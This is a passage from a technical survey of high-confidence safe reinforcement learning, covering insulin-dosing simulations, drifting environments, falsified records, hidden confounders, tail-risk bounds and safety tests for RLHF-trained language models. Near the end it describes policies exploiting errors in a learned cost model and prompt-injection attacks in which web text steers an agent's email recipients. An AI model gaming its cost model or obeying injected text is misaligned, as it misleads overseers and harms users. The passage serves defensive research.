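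The algorithm could never leave the physician's range, but Thomas and colleagues argue persuasively that this doesn't explain its safety, because the range included dangerous settings and the unconstrained version often did harm within the same limits. Those dangerous settings also made the comparison undemanding, since a candidate only had to do no worse than random settings from the whole range, including those near CR = 8.5. The supplement's example of a near-optimal policy, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, is close to the middle of the range. A patient who always used the midpoint might therefore have had fewer lows than one given random settings, and a candidate could pass the test while doing worse than the midpoint.

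The algorithm needs the random settings in the log, but a user can change the standard of comparison. Thomas and colleagues (2017) describe a constraint that keeps the probability of a bad outcome below a fixed limit, whatever its probability under the old policy.

### The Seldonian Toolkit version

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, an online tutorial with code, repeats the experiment with simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of the simulator. The developers of the original simulator revised it in 2013 because the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. This is a problem when testing a constraint on hypoglycemia. Many of simglucose's patients reached physically impossible glucose levels whatever the settings, so the tutorial uses a more stable patient, adult#008.

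The initial ranges were 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. A candidate could be any square with a third of the original area. Because there are infinitely many such squares, the algorithm used half the data to choose one and the other half to test it. An earlier version also let the size of the rectangle vary, but it overfitted, shrinking the rectangle until it contained only a few days of data. Penalizing small rectangles did not fully solve this, so the final version fixed the area.

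In 100 trials at each log length, the algorithm began to produce solutions with about 15 days of data and always produced one with about 1,000 days. It never violated the constraint, whereas an unconstrained version violated it with logs of up to 100 days. Both versions achieved similar returns.

Several features made this test easier than a real application. The Seldonian Toolkit calculated the old policy's score from 5,000 extra simulated days and gave it to the algorithm as a fixed limit, but a real user would have to estimate it from the log. The initial policy was also very poor. The tutorial's code penalizes low glucose by the fifth power of the shortfall, although its printed formula omits the exponent. With that penalty, a patient would get the initial policy's score for lows, −5.4, by spending 19% of every day at 36 mg/dL, the simulation's minimum. Lows also made up almost 90% of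 the total penalty in the objective, so the objective and the constraint rarely conflicted.

The earliest solutions rest on very little evidence. A 15-day log leaves seven or eight days for the safety test, and only two or three of those fall inside the candidate's square.

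## When the assumptions fail

In the insulin simulations, the patient's body responded to insulin in the same way throughout, every record was accurate, and the calculator drew its settings with known probabilities. Real records often do not meet these conditions. Even an exact bound depends on conditions like these and on the support condition, and a t-test also requires an approximately normal sample mean. When one of them fails, the error rate can rise far above δ, and a longer log does not always correct this.

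### Change over time

A confidence bound applies to the environment that produced the log. If users' interests or a patient's insulin sensitivity have changed since then, a policy can pass the test because of results it would no longer achieve. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) points out that no algorithm can give a guarantee if the environment may change arbitrarily, so the user has to assume some limit on the change.

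Limiting how fast the environment itself changes is usually too weak. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.95, and the probabilities of the next state shift by a total of at most 0.001 from one episode to the next. By Chandak and colleagues' formula, a policy's expected return can then change by as much as

γ / (1 − γ)² × 0.001 = 0.38

per episode. After 100 episodes the possible change is 38, and the whole range of returns is only 40.

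They assume instead that each policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time, such as a seasonal cycle. Their algorithm, SPIN, forecasts that curve:

1. For each past episode, it uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate what the candidate policy would have earned.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to a future episode.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with the wild bootstrap, which flips the sign of each episode's deviation from the curve at random, fits a new curve and repeats.
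4. It adopts the candidate only if a lower bound on its future return exceeds an upper bound on the current policy's. Each bound has level δ/2, because the current policy's future return is uncertain too.

This guarantee is approximate because the error rate approaches δ only as the log grows. SPIN also reuses old test data, as Daedalus2 does. It assumes that there are no sudden jumps, such as when a robot is damaged, and that the policy's own actions cause no drift.

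Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN at δ = 0.05 on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed in cycles. Each cell below gives the rate of safety violations, then the improvement over the initial policy.

| Algorithm | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0% / 0.85 | 19.8% / 0.12 | 15.3% / 0.07 | 11.9% / 0.07 |
| SPIN | 0% / 0.62 | 4.7% / 0.28 | 6.4% / 0.21 | 6.6% / 0.18 |
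| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% / 0.73 | 37.6% / 0.22 | 40.2% / 0.16 | 38.6% / 0.19 |

The test that ignored drift did worst when the drift was slow. When changes were fast, its estimates varied so much that it usually kept the old policy, but when changes were slow, the estimates were steady enough to allow updates that soon turned out badly. SPIN's failure rate stayed near the 5% target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. In a simulation of insulin treatment with changing insulin sensitivity, the two algorithms achieved similar improvements, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near the target.

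SPIN improves less in the first column because it allows for drift that isn't there. Forecasting needs more data than averaging because the future lies at the edge of what the log covers. Even with a straight-line trend, the simplest kind, the standard error of the next episode's forecast is about twice that of a plain average, so the same margin takes about four times as many trajectories. More flexible curves generally need even more.

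For abrupt changes, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) requires the user to state how large the change could be. Let ε be the largest possible change in the probability that the return falls below any given value. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the expected return can fall by at most ε, so subtracting ε from the lower bound keeps it valid. If the policy's true return is 0.05 above a fixed minimum, an ε of 0.02 leaves a gap of 0.03. A bound whose margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, then needs (0.05/0.03)², or about 2.8, times as much data as it would if ε were 0. If ε is 0.05, no amount of data is enough. The user has to choose ε from knowledge of the application, because it cannot be estimated from the old data.

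### Trajectories that depend on one another

Hoeffding's inequality and most of the other bounds also require independent trajectories. A patient's consecutive days may not be independent, because an illness or a stressful week affects several of them. Suppose the correlation between one day's score and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day. The variance of the average over a long log is then three times what it would be if the days were independent. A t-test at δ = 0.05 that ignores this correlation has an error rate of about 17%, and reaching the intended precision takes three times as many days.

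The betting method allows some dependence, but not this kind, because after a good day the next estimate's expected value is above μ.

A system that runs continuously may not produce separate episodes. For such data, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps influencing the process. The paper reports informative guarantees for modern off-policy algorithms on several continuous control tasks.

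### Corrupted records

A log may contain typing errors, faulty sensor readings or falsified records. In an ordinary average of returns between 0 and 1, one false record among 1,500 changes the result by less than 0.001. With importance weighting, a single record can have a weight large enough to dominate the estimate.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas measured the worst-case effect of false data in a small gridworld and on the simulated insulin patient adult#003. In each, they took a policy that was worse than the behavior policy, added false trajectories to logs of 1,500, and tested the policy with Hoeffding's inequality. With weighted importance sampling, one false trajectory was enough for the bad policy to pass. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged log. In both cases, the chance of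 passing rose from about 0% to about 100%.

The number is larger for ordinary importance sampling because its lower bound started far below zero, not because the method is more robust. Hoeffding's margin for a log of this size is about 3.1% of b, the largest possible estimate, and b was very large. With a bound that low, the test would have rejected good policies as well. Ozisik and Thomas make a similar point about weighted importance sampling, which is easier to mislead because its estimates are close enough to the truth for a small change to reverse the decision.

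Accidental errors are unlikely to be as damaging as the worst case, but they can affect many records at once. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that 49 records could correspond to a morning's data from a misconfigured insulin pump. Deleting suspicious records is unsafe because a real rare event can look just like a false record, and rare events matter a great deal for safety. Incorrect harm labels are a separate source of error, and they matter most when a learned model assigns the labels, as in some safety tests for language models.

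Ozisik and Thomas's repair, Panacea, caps the importance weights. The user states the largest number of false records the log might contain, k, and the largest rise in the lower bound that these records may cause, a. For ordinary importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality, the cap is

c = a / [k/(n + k) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k)))].

With n = 1,500, k = 10, a = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cap is about 15. To keep the original error rate, the user must also require the lower bound to exceed the usual minimum by a. This leaves less room for the margin between the estimate and the required minimum, and the cap can also lower the estimate, so the algorithm keeps the old policy more often.

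Ozisik and Thomas left the minimum unchanged in the experiments. With ordinary importance sampling and a = 0.1, the bad policy did not pass even with about 150 false records. With weighted importance sampling and a = 0.01, the bad policy needed 65 false records to pass in the insulin task, instead of one. With a = 1, one was again enough. Panacea's protection therefore depends on the user's choice of a and k, and k is hard to know when records are handwritten or automatically transcribed.

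The 2015 truncated bound also limits the effect of any one record. With a cap of 100 and 95,000 test trajectories, as in the mountain-car comparison, a single record can change the sample mean by only about 0.001. But the algorithm chooses the cap using part of the same log, and that part may also contain false records.

### Unknown action probabilities

Importance weights require the behavior policy's action probabilities. An automated system can record these when it makes a decision, but doctors and loan officers don't usually assign probabilities to their choices. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak et al.) explains that the consequences of missing probabilities depend on what the log contains.

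If the log includes the true probability of each chosen action, the importance weights are correct even if the old policy used information unavailable to the new one, such as an applicant's race or gender. The rest of the old policy need not be known.

If the log lacks the action probabilities but contains everything the decision-maker used, the user can estimate them from the data. The resulting return estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, but with a finite log, errors in the estimated probabilities can bias it, so the exact guarantee is lost. Chandak and colleagues still consider approximate bootstrap bounds usable in this case. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) call their methods in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, discussed below, inapplicable when the probabilities are missing and a hard guarantee is necessary.

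The most serious case is an action with a cause that nobody recorded. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and the log does not show which. Doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.4 for severe cases and from 0.7 to 0.9 for mild ones. Overall, doctors treat half of the patients, so the estimated probability of each action is 0.5. The estimates compare with the true recovery rates as follows:

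| Policy | True recovery rate | Estimate with an unlimited log |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' current practice | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Treat everyone | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Treat no one | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The estimates rank the two new policies in the wrong order because the untreated patients in the log were mostly mild cases who would have done well anyway. With Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05, the policy of treating no one has about an even chance of passing as an improvement when the log has 600 records, and that chance approaches 100% as the log grows. With the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, importance sampling would give the correct values for both policies.

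The easiest fix is to record the probabilities from the start, which takes no extra data. If it is too late for that, the user can assume a limit on how strongly a hidden cause could have influenced the decisions and take the worst case within that limit. In this example, the hidden severity changes the odds of treatment by a factor of nine in either direction. A limit of nine gives a worst-case recovery rate of 0.36 for treating no one, so this rule correctly rejects that policy. It would often reject good policies too, and more data would not narrow the range.

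### New environments

The guarantees so far apply to the environment that produced the logged data. A user may instead train a policy on some patients, buildings or roads and deploy it on others. The sample then consists of environments, as Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) explain in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*. They present algorithms with probabilistic guarantees, for several definitions of safety, that a policy will generalize to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments.

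Treating every trajectory as an independent observation would make the bound far too tight. Suppose a user runs a policy 1,000 times in each of ten environments. The policy's expected return varies between environments with a standard deviation of 0.1, and returns within an environment vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the overall average is 0.032, but treating the 10,000 runs as independent gives 0.005, which is about six times too small. More runs in the same ten environments would hardly reduce the actual standard error.

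The number of environments needed depends on what the user wants to show. Bounding the average return across environments to within 0.05, for returns between 0 and 1, takes about 600 environments with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the policy reaches some minimum return in at least 95% of environments takes a random sample of 59, if the policy reaches that return in all of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Raising the share to 99% takes 299. The simulator in the insulin study has ten adults. Even if they were a random sample of patients, a fixed policy that succeeded for all ten could be certified, at the same confidence, to succeed for only 74% of patients.

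These counts assume that the user knows the policy's expected return in each sampled environment exactly. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, note that Kostas and colleagues make this assumption too, although in practice the return has to be estimated from a limited number of runs. Their own method first computes a lower bound for each environment and then combines these bounds into a single guarantee:

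Pr(S(B) ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

S(B) is the share of environments in which the policy's expected return is at least B, a minimum the user chooses. The outer probability covers the choice of environments and the randomness of the runs.

In one illustrative example, an agent has to take five steps without slipping, and the chance of slipping differs between environments. With 250 environments, 1,000 runs in each and 99% confidence, the certified share stayed close to the true share across different values of B. This took 250,000 runs, but the number does not grow with the size or complexity of the environments. Because the runs come from the new policy itself, the method needs no importance weights, but it suits simulators better than untested medical treatments.

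Both guarantees apply only to new environments from the same distribution. A policy certified on patients from one hospital may fail at another whose patients are older. Even within the distribution, a certified share of 95% allows one environment in 20 to fall below the minimum, with no limit on how far.

### Averages that hide bad outcomes

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound can be on the wrong quantity. A policy that always returns 0.8 has the same expected return as one that returns 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. A lower bound on expected return cannot distinguish them, although a patient might find the second unacceptable.

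The variance of the returns would reveal the difference, but the spread of the importance-weighted returns does not measure it. In the earlier 20-dose example, the returns themselves hardly vary, and nearly all of the weighted returns' huge variance comes from the weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore estimate the variance from two expected values that importance sampling can correct separately:

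Var(G) = E_b[wG²] − (E_b[wG])².

The squared term can be estimated without bias by splitting the log in half, estimating the expected return from each half and multiplying the two estimates. Subtracting the square of a lower bound on the expected return from an upper bound on E_b[wG²] gives an upper bound on the variance.

Capping large values keeps lower bounds valid but not upper bounds. For the upper bound, Chandak and colleagues therefore subtract the largest possible value of G² before weighting and add it back afterward. The weighted values are then never positive, so any extreme values are very negative, and raising those to a floor keeps the upper bound valid.

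Bounding the variance takes more data than bounding the mean because it combines the errors of two bounds, one on the expected return and one on the expected squared return. If the expected return is 0.8 and each bound has a margin of m, the upper bound on the variance is about m + 2 × 0.8m = 2.6m too high. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ split between the two bounds, reaching a given precision takes about eight times as many trajectories as it does for the mean. In simulations of insulin treatment, recommendations and a gridworld, the exact intervals were conservative. Bootstrap intervals were narrower but could miss the true variance more often than δ allows.

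Variance also counts unusually good outcomes, so a user concerned about harm may prefer to bound the worst part of the distribution. The universal off-policy estimator, UnO, from *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, does this by estimating the probability of a return at or below every value v:

F̂(v) = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all trajectories with a return of at most v.

UnO computes confidence intervals for this probability at several values of v and divides δ among them. The true curve never falls as v increases, so these intervals also bound it between those values. Together they form a band that contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound on any feature of the distribution is that feature's lowest value among all curves that fit inside the band. A user can therefore bound the mean, the median, and the average of the worst 5% of returns at the same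 time, without a further correction for multiple tests.

Guarantees about the worst cases need the most data. Suppose the user observes a policy directly, and the band allows for a share ε of trajectories to be missing from the log, all with a return of 0. If ε is 5% or more, these trajectories could make up the entire worst 5%, so the lower bound on that group's average return is 0, whatever the log contains. With the one-sided version of Massart's result at δ = 0.05, it takes about 600 trajectories to bring ε below 5%, and about 15,000 to bring it below 1% for the worst 1%. Importance weighting increases the number of trajectories needed.

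In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, UnO's bounds on the variance and on the worst returns took more data to tighten than its bound on the median. Still, its bound on the mean was competitive with the truncated bound, and its bound on the variance often needed only a tenth as much data as the earlier method.

A user who can say in advance which outcomes are unacceptable can use a simpler method and bound how often they occur, with a return of 0 or 1, as in the earlier example of days with low blood sugar. This bound does not account for how severe those outcomes are.

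## Safety tests for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and a whole response usually counts as one action.

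Unlike a physician adjusting insulin doses, the developer of a language model can run a new policy before deploying it, because a response that no user reads does no harm. The developer therefore does not need to reweight old data, but still has to measure how harmful a piece of text is.

### High-Confidence RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues built their method, HC-RLHF, on Safe RLHF. Both methods use two sets of human comparisons. One records which response is more helpful and trains the reward model. The other records which response is more harmful and trains a cost model, C. The constraint is

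g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a random prompt, y is the response that model θ writes to it, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept.

HC-RLHF trains a candidate for helpfulness on one part of the prompts, under a stricter limit than the user's:

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, with K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m.

B is the number of responses in one training step, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the t-test's critical values for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. The inflated margin offsets the bias from comparing many versions of the model on the same data.

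The other part of the prompts is for the safety test, which computes the t-test's upper bound on the candidate's average cost:

U = C̄ + t_m × s/√m.

HC-RLHF returns the candidate if U is at most τ, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise. (The printed pseudocode compares U with 0 instead of τ, which would make the test too lenient for a negative τ.)

In the experiments, m was 4,000 and δ was 0.1, so the test's margin was 0.020 standard deviations. The training margin was much wider. If B counts the 128 responses that the four processors handled together, K was about 0.5, 25 times the test's margin. A candidate that meets the training limit should therefore pass the test easily.

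### Fresh responses instead of old ones

The safety test has to score new responses written by the candidate model, so it needs no importance weights. Chittepu and colleagues define the data set as prompts and the constraint in terms of the candidate's own responses. Their proof also requires each score to be an unbiased estimate of the candidate's cost, which in general requires the candidate to have written the response. The pseudocode is ambiguous because it describes the test data as pairs of prompts and responses, which could suggest responses recorded earlier from another model.

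Testing on fresh responses takes far less data than reweighting old ones. A language model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token is a random choice. The importance weight for an old response is therefore a product of one ratio per token. If the mean squared ratio were 1.16 per token, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the mean squared weight for a 200-token response would be about 8 trillion. With fresh responses, the sample size doesn't depend on response length, only on how much the cost varies between responses and how far the average cost lies below τ.

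Like any t-test bound, this one is approximate, but the error is usually small with 4,000 independent scores. If the costs have a skewness of 2, the Edgeworth expansion gives an error rate of about 10.4% instead of 10%. The approximation could still be poor if a few very rare responses have extreme costs.

Chittepu and colleagues also describe an exact version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires knowing the range of the costs. If that range were ten standard deviations wide, the exact version would need about 70 times as many prompts for the same margin. A learned cost model's scores often have no fixed maximum, so the designer might have to clip them, and the guarantee would then apply to the clipped cost.

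### Failure rates

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They measured the failure rate by running the algorithm 30 times on the smallest model, with τ = 0 and resampled training sets of 1,000 items. Every candidate passed the safety test and was safe on a large held-out data set, so the failure and NSF rates were both zero. By the exact binomial bound, this result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. But all the runs resampled the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 30 runs on newly collected data.

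They did not report a matching failure rate for Safe RLHF. They compared the two methods in another experiment, which used Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training items and 4,000 test items, with a single run at each limit:

| Cost limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per limit is too few to establish a failure rate. The 30 repeated runs also provide little evidence about the safety test, since it never had to reject a candidate. The strict limit during training probably explains the good results. The test would matter most when training misses its limit, as Safe RLHF's did at −9 and −12.

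### What the bound certifies

The guarantee covers the average cost, as scored by a learned model, on prompts like those in the test. Harm can still occur in individual responses, in responses that the learned model scores wrongly, and on prompts unlike those in the test.

The cost model learns only from comparisons. It uses the difference C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) to predict the probability that people will find response y₁ more harmful than y₂. Adding a constant to every cost leaves these predictions unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine which cost separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower the costs of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. A limit of τ = 0 therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of harm, and a user would need to read responses with different costs to choose a sensible limit.

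The cost model can also be wrong, and training makes its errors matter more. A LessWrong post, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, describes the usual sequence, in which a learned score reaches low error on its training data and a policy then learns to optimize it. A policy trained to lower its cost may find responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Splitting the data does not solve this, because the safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model. If that model underestimates the candidate's harm by a fixed amount, more prompts only tighten the bound around the wrong value.

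Chittepu and colleagues reply to this objection only indirectly. They note that optimizing a learned reward too hard can improve the score while the responses get worse, and they use a penalty that keeps the candidate close to the starting model. They also had gpt-4o-mini, a separate language model, judge responses to 100 new prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF's response as less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. It also rated HC-RLHF's response as more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. These ratings suggest that the lower cost reflects a real improvement, but they do not measure how often harm occurs, and the small difference in harmlessness could be due to chance.

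An average cost can also hide harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose 5% of prompts lead to harmful responses with a cost of 10, and all other responses have a cost of −3. The average cost is −2.35, so the model passes at τ = 0.

In the same example, if the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses rises above 23%, the average cost exceeds zero and the certified model becomes unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same, and they leave changes to future work. They mention that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would change the distribution.

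### Certifying harm instead of a score

Some related methods address the gap between the learned score and actual harm. In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) give a guarantee about the true reward, which their algorithm never observes. The algorithm uses only preference data and has at most a probability δ of returning a policy worse than the initial one. They tested it on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, not on language models.

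Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to correct an automated judge. Let TPR be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If a share α of all responses is harmful, the judge flags a share

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The model passes if the judge flags clearly less than this on a large set of responses. The margin allows for chance variation in both that set and the human labels.

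Suppose people label 100 responses, of which 25 are harmful, and an automated judge flags 22 of those and 6 of the 75 harmless ones. The judge then labels another 10,000 responses. A test at the 5% level can show that fewer than 25% of responses are harmful only if the judge flags at most 23.2% of them, which corresponds to a harm rate of 19.0% after correcting for the judge's errors. With the 100 human labels alone, the observed harm rate would have to be below 17.9%, so the 10,000 automated labels help only a little. If the user knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit on the corrected harm rate would rise from 19.0% to 24.1%, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

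Feng and colleagues describe their error control as valid for finite samples, but their threshold uses a normal approximation, which is least accurate for rare harms. If the judge makes no mistakes on the human-labeled set, the formula makes no allowance for judge error, just as the t-test makes no allowance for unseen harm when the log contains none.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of the new model and a reference model at every percentile, not just on average. Its method, RAD, adds up the gaps at the percentiles where the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a minimum. RAD can give more weight to the highest costs. Without such weights, this requirement is weaker than the same requirement on the average cost, because it ignores the percentiles where the new model is worse. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees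 the full improvement only if the new model's cost is not higher at any percentile.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the safety of RAD's responses depended on how it weighted costs. The cost model classified 97% of them as safe when only the highest costs had weight, 92% with equal weights and 88% when the weights focused on a single percentile, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. RAD changes the training and does not include a held-out safety test.

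A user can add a simple test for severe harm using fresh responses. If none of 4,000 responses exceeds a harm threshold that the user fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.1 limits the share of responses above that threshold to 0.058%. A model that answers a million prompts a day could still produce about 580 such responses daily.

### Regulating a policy instead of rejecting it

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects its candidate. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, instead limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The user supplies a safe policy π₀, an optimized policy π₁ and a limit α on the expected loss. The method then deploys a policy proportional to

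min(π₁(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)).

Suppose the safe policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the optimized policy gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 1, the regulated policy takes the smaller probability for each response (0.1, 0.2 and 0.1) and rescales these to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If only the third response is harmful, the risk is 10% under the safe policy, 70% under the optimized one and 25% under the regulated one. A computer can sample from the regulated policy by drawing responses from the optimized policy and rejecting some at random. Here it keeps the third response one time in seven and needs an average of 2.5 draws per response.

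The method chooses β by starting from a value that reproduces the safe policy and raising it in steps. At each step, it uses importance weights to estimate the loss from earlier data and adds a term based on the largest possible loss for the next response. It stops before the total exceeds α. A small β limits the size of the importance weights.

The guarantee for the deployed policy is

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

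where L is the loss, B is its largest possible value, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one observation were different. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss can be as high as 0.24. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's risk is at most α and that the weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to compute in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

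The expectation is over both the choice of data and the response, so this guarantee differs from a Seldonian one. Suppose a method returns a policy with a risk of 1% on 90% of data sets and 90% on the rest. Its average risk is 9.9%, which satisfies α = 0.1, but it exceeds a 10% risk limit on 10% of data sets, and a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 may do so on at most 5%. An algorithm can also meet the Seldonian guarantee and miss α. If it returns a policy with a risk of 10% on 95% of data sets and 100% on the rest, its average risk is 14.5%.

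Controlling the average takes less data. If every weight is 1 and no loss has occurred, 99 observations are enough for α = 0.01, compared with the 299 calculated earlier to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%.

Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on several tasks:

- For medical questions, they filtered false claims out of answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment used a related method that adjusts the filter, not the policy.
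- In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to learn from, policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices to the target of 20% on three data sets. In some cases the resulting predictions were also more accurate than without control.
- A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. With limits above 60%, the search slightly outperformed the uncontrolled version, probably because it wasted fewer trials.
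- In another optimization task, policy control kept violations well below a limit of 40%, while a standard method exceeded it.

These limits are more appropriate when a failure wastes an experiment than when it injures someone, and none of the tasks involved measuring harmful chatbot responses. However, the results show that a policy can be useful when controlled, even if it is too risky to deploy on its own and would fail a safety test.

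*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text. A held-out test like HC-RLHF's could check the resulting system, because the test needs only sampled responses.

### Testing individual answers and actions

A user may prefer a system that abstains on some questions to one that a test accepts or rejects as a whole. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applies abstention to language models trained with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check their answers. The method limits the error rate among the questions the model answers. This limit is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds throughout a stream of questions. If no confidence threshold meets the limit, the model answers nothing, which is similar to returning NSF.

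The method's usefulness depended heavily on the task. With a 5% limit on errors, the model answered 72% of questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.6% of its answers were wrong. At the same limit, it answered no questions on the other seven benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it answered 29% at a limit of 15% and 82% at 30%. None of the 480 test streams exceeded its error limit, although this count includes streams in which the model never answered.

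Part of the original data problem recurs when language models act as agents. Sampling a response is harmless if nobody acts on it, but an agent may send an email or run a command, which can cause harm even during a test. A developer therefore has to test such actions in a simulated environment, which may differ from the real one, or learn from old records.

Different parts of an agent's action can also carry very different risks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks in which outside text, such as a web page, influences the commands an agent sends to other software. Such text may reasonably affect the body of an email, but it should never choose the recipient. If recipients make up 5% of the fields an agent fills in, attackers control 40% of those recipients, and every other field is safe, the overall failure rate is only 2%.

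Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold and risk limit. In tests with six language models on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, their method met these limits more consistently than the alternatives. The formal guarantee holds only if new commands resemble those used to set the thresholds, or if the thresholds are reset using fresh data. Attackers who adapt to the thresholds can violate this condition, so the method's good results against adaptive attacks are experimental and not guaranteed.
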